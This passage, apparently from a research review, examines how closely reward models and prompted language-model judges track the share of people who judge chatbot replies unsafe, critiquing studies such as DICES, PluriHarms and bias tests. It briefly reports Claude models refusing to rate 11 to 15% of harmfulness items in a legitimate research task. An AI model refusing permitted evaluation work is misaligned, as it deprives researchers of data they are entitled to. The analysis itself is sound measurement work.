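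The benchmarks do provide evidence about how useful a reward model is in training. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of the same chatbot, then collected 12,190 votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy on PPE's human preferences correlated at 0.77 with how well its chatbot did, but with only nine models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. How correctly a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no relationship with the outcome, which is a reason to test individual replies rather than averages for each chatbot.

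Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. When they trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models, those scoring from about 50% to 68% on the benchmark gave similar results, provided the reward model suited the chatbot. One that scored 72.9%, but was built on a different language model from the chatbot's, raised the chatbot's score on a set of general tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5 points. Several reward models with lower benchmark scores raised it to about 60.

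## What the comparisons made so far have found

No published study appears to correlate a reward model's scores with the share of raters in a large, demographically broad pool who judge a response unsafe. Some of the closest studies use reward models but compare them with a dataset's own safety labels or with ratings of quality. Others use many safety ratings per item but test prompted language-model judges or safety classifiers instead of reward models.

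One possible reason for the lack of comparisons between reward-model scores and DICES ratings is that developers use reward models to choose between replies to the same prompt, which DICES can't test because it has one rated reply per conversation. Access to data, models or computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, since DICES-350 is public, anyone can download strong reward models such as Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, and scoring 350 conversations takes minutes on one graphics processor.

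### Reward models on safe and unsafe pairs

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested Skywork-Reward, ArmoRM and three other highly ranked reward models on safety. They took 1,183 prompts from a synthetic dataset that pairs each prompt with one safe and one unsafe response, and counted how often each model scored the safe response higher. Guessing would give 50%. Skywork-Reward did best at 92.2%, ArmoRM reached 84.8%, and the lowest result was 84.0%.

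Four of the five models were least accurate on discrimination, at 76% to 86%, and reached 90% to 96% on information hazards. Remarks about social groups also divide human raters, as the lynching-tree reply did, so reward models may be least reliable on some of the content that people disagree about most. But no panel of raters voted on the dataset's labels. A pair of responses that 5% and 95% of people would judge unsafe counts the same as a pair at 40% and 60%, so a model can rank both pairs correctly even if its scores don't reflect the difference between the pairs.

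Ghazaryan and Dönmez also had the models choose between sentences that repeat a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. The leading models favoured the contradicting sentence for race and religion but the stereotype for gender and profession, so their average bias across the four was near zero. Similarly, a modest overall correlation in a direct test on DICES might combine a strong positive correlation on some topics with a negative one on others.

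Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, the usual leaderboard, were not consistently less biased. Across 24 models, those with higher scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (rank correlation 0.56) but gender stereotypes less (−0.37). The model with the best benchmark score may therefore not be the one that best follows public judgement.

Wording made an even larger difference. One test paired morally acceptable actions with unacceptable ones. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored the acceptable action higher in only 39% of pairs when the prompt was a fixed, neutral question, but in 99.6% when the prompt included an explicit instruction. The model could evidently distinguish the actions, but its score reflected the difference only when the prompt made it relevant. DICES conversations contain no instruction to be safe, so a weak correlation on them wouldn't prove that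 a reward model had failed to learn what people object to.

### Reward scores and average human ratings

Meta made an early comparison of reward scores with human ratings in its 2023 report on the chatbot Llama 2. Three reviewers rated each answer's quality on a seven-point scale, for one set of prompts about helpfulness and another about safety. Answers with higher ratings had higher average reward scores, and Meta concluded that its reward models were well calibrated overall.

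This is encouraging but weak evidence, because averages don't show how much the scores vary at each rating. Even if the correlation between scores and ratings is only 0.30, the average score still rises steadily with the rating, and a plot of averages looks much as it would with a correlation of 0.90. Three reviewers are also too few to show what share of a population would object.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They first cleaned the data by having GPT-4 judge each pair four times. The pairs they removed included those on which GPT-4's verdicts split evenly, so the cleaned test probably lacks many of the pairs that would divide people. Accuracy on the basic harmlessness comparisons ranged from 45% for a reward model built on GPT-J, an older open language model, to 77% for Starling-34B.

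Beaver-7B got 62% of the harmlessness comparisons right but only 25% of the basic helpfulness comparisons. Random mistakes can't explain a result so far below chance, so the model must have systematically given higher scores to the replies labelled as worse, perhaps because they were more cautious. Testing Beaver-7B only on harmlessness would not reveal this.

For two of the models, Liu and colleagues also compared scores with human evaluations of individual responses, not just pairs. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a chatbot they had trained by reinforcement learning. They describe the agreement as poor for the GPT-J model and reasonable for Starling-34B, based on plots in which they split each set of responses into five parts and averaged the reward scores within each part.

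Five averages are too few to measure a correlation. If the parts were random samples, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation beyond ±0.5 about 39% of the time. If the researchers instead sorted the responses by score before splitting them, the averages would exaggerate the correlation. With 100 responses in each part, a correlation of 0.30 between individual scores and ratings would typically become about 0.95 between the averages. The experiment gives reason to distrust the GPT-J model, but it doesn't show how closely Starling-34B's scores follow human judgement.

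### Reward scores when raters disagree

The best-designed comparison for reward models so far is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which studied creative and open-ended questions. The researchers collected 15 responses to each of 50 prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five people rated the quality of every response from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. The researchers then compared the average ratings with scores from six of the top reward models on RewardBench.

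Jiang and colleagues found that the correlation between reward models' scores and people's ratings dropped substantially for responses that had similar ratings to each other and for responses that people disagreed about. It also dropped for four prompted judges and for 56 language models whose "rating" was the probability they assigned to the response. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train these systems mostly on responses that differ clearly in quality and on examples that people agree about.

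If the result carries over to safety, reward scores would follow the unsafe share least closely on contested responses. Part of the drop is arithmetic, though. A correlation depends on how much the things being predicted vary, and choosing responses with similar ratings removes much of that variation. If r is the correlation in the full set, and the selected ratings have a standard deviation u times as large as before, the expected correlation in the selection is

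r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Jiang and colleagues removed responses with unusually high or low ratings so that the rest would be similar in quality. If the average ratings follow a bell curve, their strictest filter keeps about 82% of the responses and reduces the standard deviation by about 31%, so u is 0.69. A correlation of 0.60 would then fall to 0.46, even if the reward model were just as accurate on the remaining responses as on those removed.

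The analysis of disagreement has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by Shannon entropy, which is zero when all 25 raters give the same rating and highest when they spread evenly over the five ratings. An even spread has an average of exactly 3, so responses with very high entropy all have averages near the middle of the scale. The selections were also small. The top 2% contains 15 responses, so few that a true correlation of 0.30 could easily be measured as anything from −0.25 to 0.70. The largest selection, the top 16%, contains 120.

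Entropy is also a poor measure of the disagreement that matters most for safety, because it ignores the order of the ratings. If 12 people give a response a 1 and 13 give it a 5, the entropy is about 1.0 bit. If the ratings divide about equally among 3, 4 and 5, it is nearly 1.6 bits. Entropy can therefore be higher for mild variation among satisfied raters than for a split between 1 and 5.

Repeating this analysis with the share of raters who judged each response unsafe would make the arithmetic problem worse. When raters can only answer yes or no, the most contested responses are by definition those with shares near 50%, so almost no variation remains for a reward model to predict. Splitting the raters into two halves and correlating one half's averages with the other's would be a better check. If that correlation fell as much as the reward models' did, the models would not be the cause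 of the drop.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses to the same prompt, and compared the gap in scores with the balance of preferences. The correlations again fell on similar and contested pairs. This version is closer to how developers use reward models, and the undetermined constant for each prompt can't affect it. (The paper calls its statistic Spearman's correlation in the figure captions and Pearson's in the text, so the exact size of the drops is hard to interpret.)

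None of this measures safety directly, because the researchers filtered toxic prompts out of the real chatbot conversations they used and asked raters about quality. Still, their dataset has many raters for each response and many responses for each prompt, a combination DICES lacks, and a safety study could copy the design almost unchanged.

### Reward scores and the spread of opinion

Two other studies compare the output of reward models with the full range of human answers instead of an average.

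Yang compared reward models' scores with people's opinions by turning each model's scores for the possible answers to a question into percentages. Each answer's share is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the answers. Yang then measured how closely these percentages matched people's real answers, with 1 being a perfect match. On PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, the seven models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the largest Pythia model.

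Yang's percentages depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, which makes the results hard to interpret. On a yes-or-no question where people split 60–40, a reward model that gives both answers the same score has a match of 0.91, even though it doesn't rank the more popular answer higher. A model that scores the popular answer four points higher ranks the two correctly but has a match of only 0.56, because its scores convert to about 98% and 2%. The gap between Beaver and the Pythia model could therefore come largely from the scale of their scores.

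Among demographic groups, the reward models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The ranking of income groups by how well the models matched them was very similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. For ethnic groups the average correlation was only 0.30, so there is little sign that reward models in general favour the opinions of one ethnic group.

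*Diffusion Reward Models* tests a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. The researchers compared these distributions with repeated human ratings of quality from 0 to 4. The predicted distributions were closer to the distributions of human ratings than were single scores or one fixed distribution for all responses. The predicted distributions also had several peaks more often when the raters were more divided.

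This shows that the text of a prompt and its response contains some information about how much people will disagree. An ordinary reward model can't represent that disagreement, because it may give the same score to a response that everyone finds mediocre and one that people either love or hate. However, the experiment concerns quality, and a model could predict disagreement about style well without predicting disagreement about safety.

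### Prompted judges on DICES-350

Movva and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for reward models, but with prompted language-model judges. They gave five language models instructions much like those the raters had received, and asked for one rating of each DICES-350 conversation from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). In a second version, the judge had to analyse the conversation before rating it. The table gives the correlation between each judge's ratings and the unsafe share among 112 raters:

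| Judge | Rating only | Analysis, then rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.60 | 0.55 |

A higher rating here means more danger, so a perfect judge would have a correlation near +1. GPT-4 had the best result, 0.61, so its ratings account for about 37% of the variation in the share of people who judge a response unsafe. If that share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, predicting it from GPT-4's ratings instead of guessing the average would reduce the typical error from 20 points to about 16. The human ratings are too reliable for noise in them to explain the remaining variation.

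Asking for an analysis first improved GPT-4's results and worsened those of GPT-3.5 and Llama. With 350 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.61 runs from about 0.54 to 0.67, so GPT-4 with an analysis and Llama without one are practically tied. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

GPT-4 looks much better when measured by agreement with the majority than by correlation. Its verdict differed from the majority's in only 48 of the 350 conversations, or 14%, when the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as "unsafe". The in-house experts' labels differed from the majority's in 34%, so GPT-4 came closer to the public than the experts did. But only a third of all the raters' verdicts were "unsafe", so a judge who called everything safe would also agree with the majority fairly often.

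In 27 of the 48 disagreements, GPT-4 labeled the conversation safe but most raters judged it unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given a harmless-looking answer, such as recommending open and honest communication in a relationship. In the other 21 disagreements, GPT-4 labeled the conversation unsafe but most raters judged it safe. Fifteen of those involved either a biased statement that the raters didn't consider harmful, such as a positive stereotype, or a neutral reply to a user's hateful remark.

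Movva and colleagues conclude that the raters were stricter than GPT-4 about advice and more lenient about stereotypes. They think better instructions might correct this. A prompt can state that advice counts as unsafe, but a reward model learns how to score replies only from its training data, and many labellers will have preferred replies that give advice. Reward models could therefore differ from the DICES raters even more than GPT-4 did on these conversations, but nobody seems to have checked.

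### Results for demographic groups

Movva and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely GPT-4 followed the judgements of ten groups defined by race and gender, but their dataset, DICES-350, was too small to rule out a difference.

Individual raters varied a good deal in how closely they correlated with GPT-4. The standard deviation of their correlations was 0.107 in the whole pool, and within groups it ranged from 0.075 among Latina women to 0.132 among Asian men. People in the same group should have resembled one another much more if race and gender explained most of the variation.

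Finally, the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict which of two groups had found a conversation more unsafe, comparing White raters with Black, Asian and Latino raters in turn. All three correlations between the predictions and the real differences were near zero. This is evidence that GPT-4 couldn't stand in for raters from a particular group, but the real differences were also hard to measure. With only about 25 raters in each group, the difference between two groups' shares would vary by around ten percentage points by chance, so even a very good predictor would have had a fairly low correlation.

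### Whether raters judged the last reply

A more recent analysis, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), raises a problem for every comparison that uses DICES-350. It models each rater's verdicts using features of the conversation, such as whether the user asks for advice or the chatbot asks a follow-up question. It finds that raters often judged the whole conversation, although they were instructed to judge only the last reply. Some raters also marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or disagreeing with the user. Others objected to follow-up questions, especially ones that encouraged the user to keep talking about a controversial topic.

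This may explain some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes. If a user raises a serious medical problem and the chatbot answers blandly, the ratings alone don't show whether a rater who says "unsafe" is objecting to the advice, as Movva and colleagues suppose, or reacting to the conversation as a whole.

This confusion would affect reward models more than judges. A judge that reads the entire conversation can respond to the same alarming user messages that influenced the raters. A reward model is trained by comparing two replies to the same user messages, so its scores are least likely to match the part of the unsafe share that comes from those messages. A low correlation on DICES could therefore understate how well a reward model ranks replies to the same user.

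*SimBench* uses the larger collection, DICES-990, to have language models predict how people's answers are distributed, which is close to predicting the unsafe share itself. A model is given the conversation and a question about whether the last reply is unsafe for any reason, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the possible answers. The prompt can also describe the raters by country, age, gender or education. The whole task has 27,748 questions, averaging 72 human answers each.

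Aroyo and colleagues, however, derived the verdicts in DICES-990 from answers to detailed questions, which tends to produce a higher unsafe share than asking one overall question. A language model that correctly predicted how people would answer the overall question might therefore predict a lower unsafe share than DICES-990 records, and so score worse. A fairer task would ask the model to predict the answers to each detailed question, or tell it how the verdicts were calculated.

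### Safety classifiers and personal ratings

*PluriHarms* provides newer evidence about other instruments. Researchers can't use it to test a reward model in the ordinary way, because its 100 raters, all in the United States, judged prompts, not replies. A careful reply to a request for information about self-harm can be safe even if the request seems dangerous.

The researchers tested several systems on 50 of the 150 prompts. WildGuard is a classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe. SafetyAnalyst is a model that lists a prompt's possible harms and benefits and combines them into a score. The rest were general language models, including GPT-5 and several versions of Claude. Some systems also received ratings of the other 100 prompts. These were either averages across all raters or the ratings of one person, whose ratings of the 50 test prompts the system then had to predict.

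The results are mean absolute errors, with the 0-to-100 rating scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

| System | Same prediction for everyone | Adapted to each person |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.386 | – |
| WildGuard, yes or no | 0.403 | – |
| WildGuard, probability | 0.364 | – |
| SafetyAnalyst | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.263 | – |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 0.254 | 0.196 |
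| GPT-5, with examples | 0.256 | 0.195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with examples | 0.261 | 0.208 |

WildGuard's yes-or-no labels did slightly worse than random guesses. Its probabilities did better, which fits the view that safety is a matter of degree, but they may not have beaten always answering 0.5. If the random guesses were spread evenly from 0 to 1, their expected error for a rating x is 0.25 + (x − 0.5)². Their average error of 0.386 then implies that always answering 0.5 would give an average error between 0.27 and 0.37. The error of WildGuard's probabilities falls within that range, while the general models' errors are lower than most of it.

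Adapting the predictions to each person reduced GPT-4.1's error by 23%, from 0.254 to 0.196. Giving it a written summary of the person's values reduced the error less, to 0.233. The researchers see this as evidence that safety systems should take differences in values into account. But examples of a person's ratings also show how that person uses the scale. Someone who gives every prompt at least 60 is easy to predict after a few ratings, even if their values are quite ordinary. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of people's values from the effect of how they use the scale.

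The gain is also weak evidence of how well the systems predict a population's average, because the stated aim was to predict individual ratings and the errors appear to be measured against those. If half the raters give a prompt 30 and half give it 80, the true average is 55, but a prediction of 55 is still off by 25 points for every rater. On the converted scale that is an error of 0.25, about the same as the general models' errors without personal examples.

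Some results suggest that the general models may be nearly as accurate as a single prediction can be. When given average ratings as examples, thirteen models, from small versions of Qwen to GPT-5, all had errors between 0.250 and 0.273. The spread would probably be wider if the models differed greatly in how well they predicted public opinion. The researchers could settle the question by comparing each prediction directly with the average of the 100 ratings, or with the share of people whose ratings were above a chosen cut-off.

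Refusals also complicate the comparison. Claude Opus 4 refused to rate 14.9% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.3%. If these were mostly the harmful prompts, the errors measured for the two models leave out part of the range that matters. WildGuard and SafetyAnalyst rated every item, and a reward model would too, since it always returns a number.

### Judges that imitate demographic groups

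In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) replaced human raters with language models. They sorted prompts from DICES into 14 areas of safety and had another model write extra prompts for areas with few examples. Gemma-7B, GPT-4o and Llama-2-7B then rated the prompts from 0 (safe) to 1 (maximum risk). Each prompt came with a description of a person, including gender, age, education and ethnicity.

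GPT-4o had the highest reliability, 0.87, and the lowest demographic sensitivity, 0.12, which means that the ratings changed little with the description of the person. Naseem and colleagues regard this low sensitivity as a success because it suggests that the evaluation is consistent across groups.

This consistency across groups could just as well be a failure when the task is to predict an unsafe share. Real groups sometimes differ widely, as when 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters objected to the lynching-tree reply. A judge that gave the same rating for both groups would be wrong about at least one of them. The reliability and sensitivity figures don't compare the judges with people, so they can't show whether the ratings resemble anybody's opinions. The finding fits GPT-4's failure to predict group differences in DICES-350, but doesn't confirm it.

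The size of the collection is also puzzling. Naseem and colleagues report 43,050 samples, exactly the number of sets of answers in DICES-350, but the two parts of DICES together contain only 1,340 conversations. Although the researchers describe removing duplicates, they may have treated each person's answers about a conversation as a separate prompt. If so, the collection contains far fewer than 43,050 different prompts.

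### The results side by side

The statistics in this table measure different things, so an instrument with a higher number in one row isn't necessarily better than one with a lower number in another.

| Study | Instrument | Raters | What they rated | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghazaryan and Dönmez | Five reward models | None (labels from the dataset) | Pairs of safe and unsafe responses | Accuracy | 84.0% to 92.2% |
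| Meta's Llama 2 report | Meta's reward models | Three per answer | Quality of answers, including answers to safety prompts | Average score at each rating | Scores rise with ratings |
| Liu and colleagues | Two reward models | Human evaluators | Responses from one chatbot | Plots of averages | Poor for the GPT-J model, reasonable for Starling-34B |
| Jiang and colleagues | Six reward models | 25 per response | Quality of 750 responses | Correlation with average rating | Lower for similar or contested responses |
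| Yang | Seven reward models | PRISM participants | Chatbot replies | Match between distributions, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| *Diffusion Reward Models* | Reward model that outputs distributions | Several per response | Quality of responses | Distance between distributions | Closer than single scores |
| Movva and colleagues | Five prompted judges | 112 per conversation | Safety of the last reply in 350 conversations | Correlation with the unsafe share | 0.45 to 0.61 |
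| *PluriHarms* | WildGuard and SafetyAnalyst | 100 per prompt | Harmfulness of prompts | Mean absolute error, same prediction for everyone | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| *PluriHarms* | GPT-5 with examples | 100 per prompt | Harmfulness of prompts | Mean absolute error | 0.256, or 0.195 when adapted to each person |
| Naseem and colleagues | Three prompted judges | None | Nothing (the judges rated prompts) | Reliability of the judges' own ratings | Up to 0.87 |

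## What a weak correlation would show

Suppose a researcher scores the 350 conversations in DICES-350 with a reward model and finds a correlation of −0.20 between the scores and the unsafe share. The 95% interval runs from −0.30 to −0.10, so there is probably some relationship, but the scores account for only 4% of the variation in the shares. The correlation could be this weak because of faults in the test, the reward model or its training data, and each fault calls for a different remedy.

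### Noise, range and per-prompt constants

Noise in the ratings is the easiest explanation to rule out. DICES-350 has so many raters that an observed correlation of about −0.20 would barely change after correcting for noise. With three raters per response and a narrow range of true shares, noise can limit the size of the correlation to as little as 0.32, and the same −0.20 would become −0.63 after correction. Correlating the shares from two random halves of the raters shows how much noise weakens the correlation.

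A narrow range of shares weakens the correlation even if the shares are measured exactly. If the shares in the test vary half as much as those among the responses a developer chooses between, a correlation of −0.20 in the test implies about −0.38 among those responses. This assumes that the reward model is equally accurate over the wider range, which researchers can check by adding responses that almost everyone or almost nobody judges unsafe.

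The correlation could also be weak because training leaves a constant free for each prompt and DICES has only one rated reply per conversation. If arbitrary differences between prompts make up three-quarters of the variance in the scores, they weaken a correlation of −0.40 to −0.20. The best check is to collect dense ratings of several replies to each prompt. An easier check, which needs no new ratings, is to have one chatbot write 20 replies to each of the 350 prompts, score them, and subtract each prompt's average from the score of its rated reply. If the correlation becomes much stronger, the constants were weakening it. If it stays weak, the result is hard to interpret, because the subtraction also removes any accurate information in the scores about which prompts attract unsafe replies.

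### Preferences that are not about safety

The weak result could also mean that the scores reflect preferences that have little to do with safety. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from MOOVE, an online platform where at least 736 clinicians compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians picked the better of two answers and rated each on several criteria from −2 to +2, with negative ratings for unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable content.

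This makes it possible to compare each clinician's preference with the same clinician's view of the harm. The table covers up to 5,168 comparisons, depending on the criterion:

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated worse | Both rated the same | Preferred answer rated better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
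| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Elhassan and colleagues' figures support a milder claim than their conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. When clinicians gave two answers different ratings for harmlessness, they preferred the less harmful one about 93% of the time. The problem is the 42% of comparisons in which they saw no difference in harm, because training on those choices leads a reward model to score equally safe answers differently. The 93% may also be too high, since a clinician who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything.

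The researchers then tried to predict the clinicians' choices from different features of the answers. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², on which 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Harmlessness and accuracy ratings reached 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, reached 0.588. All the features together reached 0.731, so the harmlessness and accuracy ratings added only about 0.14 to the surface features. However, it is strange to call completeness a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can make an answer dangerous.

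Their comparison of whole language models is less reliable. They report a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference rank and the rate of harmlessness failures, but the 12 models in their main results table give a correlation close to zero. The models also answered different sets of questions.

To find out whether preference explains a weak correlation, researchers can ask the same people which replies they prefer and which they judge unsafe. If scores are related to safety only through preference, the correlation between score and unsafe share should equal the correlation between score and preference multiplied by the correlation between preference and unsafe share. For example, if score and preference correlate at 0.70, and preference and unsafe share at −0.30, score and unsafe share should correlate at −0.21. In that case, the reward model would be predicting preferences well, and the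 remedy would be different training data. If scores correlated at only 0.20 with preference, the problem would be the reward model itself.

### A score labelled "safety"

Some reward models score several qualities separately, which offers another way to test this explanation. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which computes 19 scores and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The model's download page, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists scores for qualities such as helpfulness, verbosity and code style. Only one, "beavertails-is_safe", refers to safety in its name. If this score's correlation with the unsafe share were −0.60 and the combined score's were −0.20, mixing safety with other qualities would be the likely cause of the weaker correlation.

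The score's name doesn't prove that it measures safety, let alone safety as the public sees it. BeaverTails is a dataset of chatbot answers labelled safe or unsafe, so at best the score estimates what its labellers would have said. The developers also fitted all 19 scores by linear regression on the same internal features of one language model, training only the last layer. If those features mix safety with general quality, the safety score will rise for any well-written answer.

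A fair test of the safety score needs pairs of answers matched on quality or on safety. The score should differ a lot between a safe and an unsafe answer of similar quality, and hardly at all between a good and a poor answer that are equally safe. Ordinary preference data can't show this, because safety, clarity and helpfulness vary together in it. Even an accurate safety score may predict people's choices badly in that data if they mostly chose for other reasons. ArmoRM returns 19 scores in a fixed order, so researchers also have to match them carefully to the developers' list of names. A mistake in the order would label a score for something else, such as code style, as "safety".

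### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

Scores can also depend on how a response is written. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

A test for length bias used school mathematics questions with three answers each: a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. Without this bias, a reward model would favour the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or long. The DeBERTa model favoured the correct answer more often when it was long, while several newer models did so less often. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards long answers, and apparently overcorrected. A researcher therefore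 can't assume that a reward model gives long replies higher scores.

When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score wrong answers higher when the answers sounded certain. If the public considers cautious medical advice safer than confident advice, this bias would give higher scores to the advice that more people judge unsafe, which would weaken the expected negative correlation between scores and unsafe shares.

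Reward models' preference for replies that agree with the user could also weaken the correlation. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The people who talked to the chatbot in DICES were trying to provoke it, so a reply that agrees with a hostile user could get a high score even though a large share of people judge it unsafe.

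Length is less important than it may appear. On RewardBench 2, the Skywork model's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length across all responses. Among 64 replies to the same prompt, however, the correlation averaged only about 0.10 in absolute value over the five models. If length had a correlation of 0.4 with the unsafe share, controlling for length would change the score–share correlation from −0.20 to −0.35 across all responses, but only from −0.20 to −0.26 within prompts.

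Fein and colleagues also developed a way to remove a bias from the reward model itself, which gives a more direct check than a statistical control. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists for long correct answers and for concise ones, and take the difference, scaled to length one, as a direction p. They then subtract the part of each list that lies along this direction:

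h′ = h − (p · h)p

The model computes the score from h′ instead of h. With 64 replies per prompt, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In the hypothetical study, the researcher would rescore the 350 conversations this way. If the correlation with the unsafe share strengthened from −0.20 to −0.50, length bias had been hiding most of the relationship.

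The method didn't fix the bias toward agreeing with the user, because every correction that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. A researcher could check for this bias by reversing the opinion in the user's message while keeping the reply the same. If the score changed a lot but human raters saw little change in safety, that would be clear evidence of the bias.

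### Other labellers and another definition of harm

The people who labelled the training data may have had a different idea of harm from the people who rated the test conversations. Anthropic, for example, deliberately gave the crowdworkers who labelled its helpfulness and harmlessness data no definition of harm. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) found that most of them tried to draw out something racist, violent or illegal, but some asked what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup or whether time only flows forward. Training gives a comparison of two replies about soup the same weight as a comparison of two replies about a violent crime.

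The auditors also read about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. They considered only 11.8% acceptable, because in these the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot gave no useful answer and, for instance, wrote nonsense or repeated the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

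These percentages are weaker evidence against the data than they seem. A choice between two harmful replies still shows which is worse, and a reward model needs that information to rank responses that many people judge unsafe. Nonsense replies would make a chatbot trained on this data less useful, but they might not weaken the correlation with the unsafe share, since few people would call nonsense unsafe. The auditors also did the classification themselves, so the figures reflect only a few people's judgement.

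The words in the prompts are a bigger concern for this explanation. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpfulness data. A model could learn from this to associate some groups with danger. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small language models on the data and report that this can make models too cautious, more so for some demographic groups than others. But they used direct preference optimization, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward model would learn.

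Telling a reward model whose views to represent doesn't seem to make its scores match those views better. Yang added text such as "I was born as a female" to survey questions and compared the scores with that group's answers. The effects were small, and most models matched the group better without the added text. Without it, the models were fairly consistent in which groups they matched best, with average rank correlations between models of 0.80 for age groups and 0.83 for political parties. A mismatch with the public could therefore be common to many reward models, at least older ones like these.

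Researchers can separate the effect of the people from the effect of the definition by collecting two more sets of ratings. People recruited in the same way as the original labellers rate the test replies twice, once under the original instructions (adapted to single replies) and once with the DICES questions. The correlations might then look like this:

| Raters | Instructions | If the definition is the cause | If the people are the cause |
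|---|---|---|---|
| Like the original labellers | Original | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Like the original labellers | DICES | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| DICES-350 raters | DICES | −0.20 | −0.20 |

If even the original instructions and the original kind of labeller gave only −0.20, neither would explain the weak result.

### Values inherited from the base model

Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and some of that model's biases remain after the training on human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its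 highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

They extended the test to ten leading reward models and 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored words that psychologists had classified as being about either individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", or relationships, such as "family" and "friends". On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and relationship words lower. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

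To find the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma with identical settings and preference data. The gap between the two was widest at the start, and with about 77,000 comparisons it narrowed only during the first third of training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. But reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

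This is strong evidence that the choice of base model affects scores, but only for one-word answers about values. Whether a reply offends people depends on much more than a preference for "love" or "freedom", so the effect on the unsafe share could be negligible. Ghazaryan and Dönmez give some reason to think it isn't. They found a link between models' benchmark scores and how well the models avoided racial and religious stereotypes, but it disappeared when they compared each model only with others from the same base-model family. The family also predicted the avoidance of these stereotypes better than the benchmark score did.

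To check whether the base model matters, one can train reward models from several different base models, and several more from a single base model with different random seeds, all on the same preference data. The base model matters if the correlation with the unsafe share varies much more between base models than between seeds. This takes more compute than the other checks, but Christian and colleagues needed only models with two to three billion parameters.

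Several moderate faults can together produce a weak correlation. If scores correlate at 0.70 with preference, preference correlates at −0.60 with the unsafe share, and per-prompt constants halve the result, the product is −0.21. A researcher who finds one cause should therefore correct for it and check how weak the correlation still is.

### What a weak correlation costs in training

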